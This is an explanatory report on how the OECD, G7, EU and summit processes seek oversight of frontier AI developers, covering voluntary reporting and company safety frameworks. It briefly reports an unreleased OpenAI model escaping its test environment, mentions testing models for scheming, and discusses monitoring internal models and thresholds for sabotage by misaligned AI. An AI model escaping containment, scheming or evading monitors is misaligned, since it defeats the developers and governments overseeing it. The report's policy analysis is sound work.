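# How intergovernmental bodies work with private AI developers: company reporting, risk assessment and conditions for release

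## Why intergovernmental bodies need the cooperation of AI developers

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or standing process that several states run together. Examples include the United Nations, the G7 (a group of seven large industrial democracies) and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets economic standards and gathers statistics). Since 2023 such bodies have tried to gain some oversight of the most capable artificial intelligence models, but private companies, known as developers, train these models and decide on their release. A public body that wants to know what a new model can do, or to delay its release until somebody has checked it, needs the help of the developer, which earns money by releasing it.

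The European Union belongs in the same discussion, with one large difference: it can pass laws that apply to companies directly.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and translate a contract, so nobody can list all its uses or misuses in advance. Governments used much the same idea at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, places at the frontier those models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

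By that definition, the frontier moves with every release. Lawmakers need a steadier test, and the EU's initial one is computing power. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of models above that line at about 33 in July 2025, although the experts who drafted the EU's guidance meant to cover 5 to 15 companies. The paper calls this a notable discrepancy, but the gap may be smaller than it looks, since one company can have several models over the line.

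Universities once built a good share of the important AI models, but companies now build almost all of them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Academia alone produced one, and companies and universities together produced five. OpenAI led with 19, ahead of Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI curates the list of notable models by hand and can include models for their historical significance or citations, so "notable" is a wider class than "frontier". Companies' share of frontier models is probably even higher, because the models with the largest training runs come from industry.

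The companies are also concentrated in two countries. Researchers at US institutions contributed to 50 of the notable models and researchers in China to 30, while South Korea came third with 5. Most members of any large intergovernmental body are therefore not home to a leading developer, and a company's home government is the one whose law binds it most directly.

### What only the developer knows

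Outsiders know little about a model before its release, and in some respects they know less than they did a few years ago. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stopped publishing parameter counts, training data sizes and training times for several of their largest systems. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Training compute is a partial exception, because outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI does so from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it, or by calculating how many operations the model's design and dataset would require. When neither method works, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is public. These estimates show the trend well enough, but they are a weaker basis for deciding whether a particular model has exceeded a legal compute threshold. For that, a regulator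 would want the developer's own records.

Internal test results are harder to reconstruct. Developers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their models before release, a practice called red-teaming, but they rarely disclose the results on "a common, externally comparable set of benchmarks", according to the AI Index, as quoted by AI News. A regulator comparing two companies' safety results often cannot tell which model is more dangerous. Disclosure in general is not improving either. A commentary from Fudan University notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers publish about their models, fell from 58 to 40.

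Intergovernmental bodies also depend on developers for information about unreleased models and about near misses during testing. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had broken out of its closed test environment, and it paused training of its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The details came from the company's own technical report. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not public. That figure comes from unnamed sources and includes tests in which staff deliberately provoked the model, so it is not a count of accidents. Outside researchers detected some activity themselves, but mainly where a model had reached the open internet and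 left traces there, and they cannot detect an escape attempt that fails inside a company's network.

### How a public body can reach a company

International agreements are made between states. A text that diplomats agree on in New York or Paris does not legally bind a company in California until a body with authority over that company turns it into law.

The Bletchley Declaration is a good illustration because twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to it, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined a year later. The summit's purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.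 They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. But they only encouraged developers to be open, as the context allowed, about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities, and the declaration contains no deadlines or penalties for companies. Each government could choose its own policies, according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

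National law would be the next step, and the developers' home governments matter most here. In September 2026, the leaders of twenty states and the President of the European Commission went further than Bletchley in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the American nor the Chinese government was on the published list. Even if all twenty states changed their laws, they could reach most leading developers only as foreign companies selling into their markets.

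The EU influences developers by controlling access to several hundred million customers, and developers have reorganised themselves to keep that access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the EU, and gives the subsidiary's board oversight of risk for EU purposes. The document also serves as the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires of OpenAI. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Control over market access gives the EU strong influence over products on sale in Europe, but less over a model that a company runs only for its own staff in San Francisco.

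The G7, the OECD and the UN have no comparable power over companies and can only invite them to take part. Companies that accept the OECD's invitation describe their own practices. OpenAI, for example, wrote in a report published on the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* page that more than 100 outside testers had worked on its GPT-4o model before launch. A national institute can be in a similar position, as the UK AI Security Institute is. It has the skill to test the most advanced models but no enforcement power, and Soder and Prović describe it as more a technical partner to industry than a regulator.

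### Declarations, commitments, codes and duties

Officials use four main instruments. The practical differences lie in whom each one binds and in what happens to somebody who ignores it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The signatories, politically but not in law | Criticism from other signatories and the public | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
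| Voluntary commitment | The companies that make the promise, politically but not in law | Bad publicity; no legal penalty of its own | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 |
| Code of practice | Companies that adopt it as their way of meeting a law | Closer scrutiny, and the law's own penalties if the company has also broken the law | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 |
| Binding duty | Every company within the law's scope, whether or not it agreed | Fines, orders, removal from the market | EU AI Act |

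The titles of these documents don't reliably show how binding they are. The G7's "Code of Conduct" for advanced AI, from its Hiroshima Process, has no statute behind it, so in practice it is a set of voluntary commitments. The EU's Code of Practice is also formally voluntary, but it is backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company may refuse the code and prove by other means that it complies with the AI Act, though Soder and Prović expect regulators to scrutinize companies that refuse more closely.

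A voluntary commitment may have no enforcement, even when it is announced with much ceremony. In September 2026 President Trump published a White House Accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. Companies often report on their own progress in meeting such commitments. Before a summit in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its progress with the Bletchley and Seoul pledges and said it was still committed to them.

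Some texts belong to more than one type. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is a declaration for the governments and a voluntary commitment for the companies.

### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Other developers define these stages slightly differently, but the order is much the same. Following a hypothetical model through them shows where a public body can get involved.

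During training, the model sits in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to the outside, and its developer measures what it can do as it improves. European rules already apply in part at this stage. A company that follows the EU code must assess the risks at milestones it has set in advance and compare the results with risk thresholds, the levels of danger that require it to act. It must then decide whether to go on, add safeguards or halt. The public body can therefore require an assessment, but the company carries it out and draws the conclusion. If something goes wrong, the company may have to report it. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

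Next, the company's own staff start using the model, perhaps to write code or help train its successor, before customers have access to it. OpenAI's framework covers models at this stage only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. This coverage is limited for a period in which a very capable model may be doing real work.

OpenAI has described how it decides whether to release a model. It first runs automated tests that indirectly measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If the scores are high enough to suggest that the model has reached a new tier of risk, staff also weigh evidence from expert red-teaming, consultations and outside evaluators. They then make what the company calls a holistic judgment. If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model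 until it has added more safeguards.

A government testing institute can examine the model at this stage if the developer gives it access. The UK institute does this work, and so does its American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Under the EU's code, developers send a model report setting out their risk assessment and safeguards to the AI Office, which supervises the law on general-purpose models. But they submit it when the model goes on the market or shortly afterwards, which is late for anyone hoping to influence the decision to release it.

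Before release, the developer has almost all the power to stop a model. Afterwards, the AI Office can demand information, interview staff, impose fines and, in extreme cases, call for the model's removal from the market. How much removal achieves depends on how the developer released the model. Users reached 45 of the notable models of 2025 through the developer's own interface, which the developer can switch off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so no order to the developer can recall the copies that other people have already downloaded.

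### Main arrangements, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1 November 2023: Twenty-eight countries and the EU agree to the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: Leading developers make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- November 2024: Government testing institutes hold the first meeting of their international network.
- February 2025: The OECD opens its reporting framework for companies under the G7's Hiroshima Process.
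- July 2025: The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- 2 August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 21 September 2026: Leaders of twenty states and the European Commission call for mandatory testing before release.
- 23 September 2026: The UN Security Council meets on AI.
- 29 September 2026: Six US companies sign the White House Accord.
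- Mid-October 2026: The White House's AI task force adopts its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.
- 9 November 2026: Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Call.

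## Company reports published by the OECD

A company that builds or uses advanced AI can file a public report with the OECD on how it manages the risks. Filing is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the reports are true. By the end of November 2026, its site listed 60 reports, including two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

### The Hiroshima Process and its Code of Conduct

The reports follow from a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. The group's leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan that May, and in December their digital ministers adopted a package of documents on advanced AI. The package includes a set of principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses such systems, and the International Code of Conduct, which gives developers more detailed guidance through eleven actions.

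Under the Code, a developer should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release, and monitor for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. It should publish what its systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose its risk management policies. It should also invest in security, including protection against theft of a model's trained parameters. The remaining actions concern ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, safety research, work on global problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and copyright. These aims are broad enough that two companies could both claim to follow them while doing very different things.

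The G7 therefore wanted a way to check whether organisations were applying the Code. At Trento in March 2024, its ministers committed to monitoring this and asked the OECD to work out how. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer on 20 organisations from ten countries, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). It opened the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* named thirteen companies that had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All thirteen filed a report that year, although Amazon's came out in October, six months after the first deadline.

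### How a company files a report

The company must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that now works jointly with the OECD), or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule excludes companies from some countries whose governments support the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest outside assessment, counts 13 such countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Nigeria. It was written for two Washington policy institutes, Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

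The company then fills in a questionnaire. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains the first version, which had 39 questions under seven themes. The examples below are paraphrases.

| Theme | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How do you test whether a model is fit to leave development? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How do you limit access to the parameters of unreleased models? |
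| Transparency reporting | 5 | Do you publish your systems' capabilities, limits and inappropriate uses? |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Do you report information about incidents publicly? |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | How can users know that they are dealing with an AI system? |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What research are you doing to reduce social and environmental risks? |
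| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support training in digital skills? |

One of the 39 questions, on whether the company uses incident reports to find risks, had a yes-or-no box, and the rest left space for free text. No question required a company to name a particular model or give a test score.

Before submitting, the company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD Secretariat then checks that the company comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. The Secretariat publishes submissions in full, though it may also ask for supporting information that stays private. The OECD tells companies to leave out anything confidential, so the reports omit much of what a regulator would most want to know. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a developer's model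 report is confidential and covers a single model.

Companies that complete the process and commit to the Code can have their name and logo displayed on the OECD's site under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD states that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can remove a company that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report. The Secretariat does not check the substance of reports, so someone else would probably have to discover the problem first, perhaps a journalist or a former employee.

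A company can also lose its listing if it goes more than a year without a new report. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 had reported again by the end of November 2026. SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs were among the nine that had not, and their old reports were still on the site.

### Two answers to one question

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first reports on 15 April 2025. One question was about how they test a model, for example by red-teaming, to decide whether it is fit to move beyond development.

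In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI wrote that people and automated systems attack its models before release, and that it draws on a standing network of outside experts. Its main example was GPT-4o. The outside testers for that model spoke 45 languages between them and had access to successive versions over several months, while OpenAI was still adding safeguards. OpenAI also named the American and British government institutes and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo. Apollo had tested a later model, o1, for scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), and METR had tested how well o1 could work on its own.

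Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Most of the report's other answers do the same.

In its answer, OpenAI names some of the testers and describes roughly what access they had. This information is useful, and an outsider could check it with METR or Apollo. But OpenAI gives no test results and does not say what result would have stopped a release. It refers readers to its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, for findings. The examples were also already old. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the answer does not mention GPT-4.5, which it had released in February 2025.

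The difference in length doesn't reliably show which company tests more thoroughly, since Anthropic's website may well have held more detail than OpenAI's five paragraphs. But Anthropic can change its website at any time, and the OECD's copy preserves only the links to it, so the report will be of little help to someone in 2027 who wants to know what Anthropic was doing in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues raise the same concern about links in general and recommend that companies answer inside the form, even if that means copying text from elsewhere.

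### The first round and what analysts made of it

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. Its *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists large American developers and Japanese technology and telecoms companies alongside much smaller organisations, including Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. By late November the total was 24 reports. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese and seven American, and no other country had more than two. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

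The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analysed 20 reports. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, sets out ten findings. Many organisations described red-teaming and the use of AI tools to test other AI systems. Organisations with highly capable models had set capability levels at which they would add safeguards. Companies selling to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools for marking AI-generated content, but few organisations had adopted them.

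This is valuable as a survey of what companies say they do. But when the OECD (2025) announced the results, it stated that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". Its evidence was the companies' descriptions of their own work, which it had not verified, so the reports support only the claim that developers reported taking such steps.

The reports also varied widely. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed part of this variation to the unstructured form and noted that companies often named EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. Some of the practices in the reports may therefore owe more to EU law than to the G7's Code.

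Bogen and colleagues examined the problem of comparing reports more closely. They read the 24 reports available by late November, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 responses to a survey. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the AI field as a whole. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with documentation of specific models, and one focused on models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers, which are organisations that use AI systems. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links.

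As a result, two companies may answer the same question about different things. If one describes a policy for the whole company and the other describes its tests of a single model, a customer comparing the answers cannot tell which supplier is safer.

The companies' answers were hard to compare, and even the detailed ones were hard to check. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether a company does something without requiring it to explain how. They also noted that companies under intense scrutiny may give less detail and direct readers to documents they control, even though they have the resources to answer fully.

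Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and are donors to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. Brookings says that donations did not influence the findings. The paper still criticizes large developers fairly sharply, but it does not recommend that anyone verify the reports.

### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 of its reporting form in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). The new form distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It has a simpler layout for small firms and also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

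The largest improvement for readers is that several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so analysts can count the answers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) does this for 31 organisations that reported between June and September. Of these, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments that covered the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model. This is a real gap, because an agent's access to a payment system or a company's files can matter as much as the model inside it. The gap would have been harder to find in the 2025 reports, which had free-form answers.

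These figures still depend on unverified answers, and they now come from a more mixed group. The OECD (2026) presented the revision as an extension "beyond large model developers", and it has had that effect. France had no reports in 2025 but has nine of the 31 in the new batch, more than any other country. One is from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a simple count gives its answers the same weight as OpenAI's. The wider range is useful to readers interested in how ordinary businesses manage AI, but it adds little to what outsiders know about frontier models.

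More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form, but by the end of November fewer than half of those on the OECD's list of pledges had a report on its site. Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, was among those without one. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not named among the reports from either year.

The OECD has not yet published a full analysis of the second round. It originally planned to include reports received by 1 September 2026, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page still gave that date after the launch. In November, the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gave a later cutoff of 15 January 2027. For now, the available results are the early findings that OECD staff have published as blog posts.

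### The case for voluntary reports, and its limits

Supporters argue first that companies can learn from each other. A company that has never written an incident plan can read how Microsoft or Fujitsu handles incidents, and answering the questions can expose gaps in its own practices. Several participants told the OECD that the process had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical, legical and executive staff. This seems plausible, especially for firms with little experience of managing AI risk. But these accounts come from organisations that chose to take part, and better internal communication does not necessarily make a model safer.

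A common format could also save work. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), Ségerie and Salter, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU's rules. They found that 80% of the questions touched on matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of the questionnaire, aligned strongly or partially with the rules. A company that has already prepared evidence for the EU could reuse much of it, and readers in countries with no such law would see a public version.

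Reporting to the OECD is voluntary, and organisations in eleven countries have given public answers in less than two years. Stricter checks might have kept many of them away. Participants strongly objected even to ranking the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. That concern is reasonable while nobody verifies the answers, because a ranking would favour the company with the most polished account of itself. Outside groups that score companies independently can use evidence beyond the companies' own answers.

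The same lack of comparison weakens the commercial motive for reporting. The OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* presents the view of Salesforce, a business software company, that openness can help a firm compete. This requires customers to be able to tell which companies are careful, and Bogen and colleagues warn that customers often cannot. They also warn that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose their weaknesses.

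The most serious objection is that the reports generally cover a developer's policies rather than test results for particular models. If a government wants to know whether a model due for release next month could help somebody make a biological weapon, a report can show that the developer has a policy of testing for this. It will not normally show whether the developer completed the tests on this model, what the results were, or whether the safeguards held up. The reports also appear too rarely for this purpose. OpenAI's two reports were published almost eighteen months apart, long enough for a developer to release several new models. For decisions about a particular release, the objection seems correct to me, and the OECD's defenders mostly do not claim otherwise.

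Some of this could change without a new law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings. They also suggest that companies update their reports in response to events such as a large jump in capability or a major incident, and they propose that governments count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts. The OECD could ask harder questions without driving away small firms, because Version 2.0 already separates model developers from everybody else. It could ask the few companies at the frontier to name their models and give test results, and leave the form unchanged for a school or a metro operator.

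## Company safety frameworks and the decision to release a model

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers each promised to write down how much risk they would accept and not to release a model that exceeded that limit. Each company chose its own limit and can change it. These promises were more specific than the OECD's questionnaire, which opened nine months later and in which companies describe their policies.

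### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit that the UK and South Korea co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories. Others came from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI), the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), South Korea (Naver and Samsung) and China (Zhipu). More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to 20 by February 2025.

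The commitments are organised around three outcomes, according to the summary in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the first, which concerns risk, a signatory should assess the dangers of a model throughout its life, including before and during training. It should set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it will stay below them. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

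The second outcome is accountability, which means giving named people the responsibility and resources to carry out the commitments. The third is transparency, which means that companies should publish how they are applying the commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if disclosure would do more harm than good. They should also explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing risk, so a company that involves no outsiders could meet this commitment by saying so.

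Signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, but several missed the deadline. The commitments set no common risk threshold. They provided for home governments to have input into companies' thresholds only "as appropriate", and gave no public body the power to reject one.

### How a framework leads to a release decision

OpenAI's assessment of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 shows the usual steps.

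A company first chooses which dangers to track, then defines a threshold for each. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the first of two levels, High, if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the second, Critical, if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

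OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. After further tests, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped Astra could find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level.

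The result determines which safeguards the company needs. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then recommends what to do. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

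The framework gives no number for "sufficiently", so two careful people could agree on every test result and still disagree about release.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company recently declared that it has met this threshold. The worry is that such a model would speed up the development of its successors, so that other dangers would arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

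A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation and suggest further acceleration.

Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when two years' worth of progress happens in one. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which multiply to give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would therefore give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) in a year. An 18-fold scaleup would be twice the usual gain but only about 1.3 times the usual rate, because progress compounds. Anthropic compares the current rate both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest it has seen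 without such help over at least three generations of models.

Under the July revision, AI tools that only offset a slowdown in human-led progress would not meet the threshold. Suppose human-led progress slowed to a threefold scaleup a year, and AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate, giving two threefold scaleups a year instead of one, but overall progress would not be accelerating. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement. This is defensible, but AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the threshold applies.

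On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this statement with an Anthropic document about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. In that document the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, since the document is about one model and the statement to investors is about where research is going.

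Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this stage, it plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work, use other AI systems to search the logs for problems, and systematically test how its models behave. It also plans to publish the results in Risk Reports, which at least one disinterested outside expert would review. A separate column of recommendations for the whole industry lists much stricter measures, including security strong enough to resist the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to taking these measures on its own.

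Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down in some ways. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

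### Three current frameworks compared

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The framework follows the same general method as the other two but differs in its details. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without additional safeguards.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
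|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement | Critical capability levels, with additional tracked levels in some areas |
| Internal use | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Safety reviews for some large internal deployments |
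| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The company's own governance bodies |
| If rivals are less careful | No promise to delay, with some exceptions | May relax safeguards, under conditions | In the 2025 version, adoption could depend on other developers |

The dangers a company chooses to cover already affect what it has to do. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyberattacks, a danger for which Anthropic has no separate threshold. The same model could therefore trigger the strictest rules at OpenAI and no cyber rule at Anthropic, although Anthropic may deal with the danger under other policies.

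**Internal use.** Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on, and any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews from public launches to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI has recently gone beyond the text of its framework by testing a model's alignment, and how easily monitors can detect its bad behaviour, before staff can use it outside the research environment. This step matters because the models staff use can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

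Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic gives them a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The review is compulsory only if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic and has no financial stake in it, can also ask for a review. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so their comments may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

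OpenAI began a different arrangement in November 2026, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four independent evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work on site. The arrangement includes rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Google's framework appears to have the fewest provisions of this kind. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, finds the new version better overall but calls its governance section "thin" and says it leaves much to internal judgment.

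All three companies have worried that stopping alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

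Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no such promise when a competitor is close behind and lacks strong safety measures, though it says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. A firm promise would hurt the company most in that case, which is probably also the one the public should worry about most. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others would create the risk anyway, its board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

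The Seoul text has no exception for the behaviour of rivals. A company could argue that the text allows it to define its own thresholds, including relative to what other developers are doing. That reading is possible, but it would greatly weaken a promise not to release a dangerous model "at all".

### What companies have loosened and tightened

Anthropic has changed its central promise the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with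 weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

Some smaller changes also loosened Anthropic's requirements. In October 2024 the company lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, explaining that the shorter interval had left too little time for thorough tests. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to resist. Eight days later it activated that level for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's reason was that the threats at that level did not depend much on a few employees stealing the model, which may well be right. The timing still shows that a company can easily change a requirement just before having to meet it.

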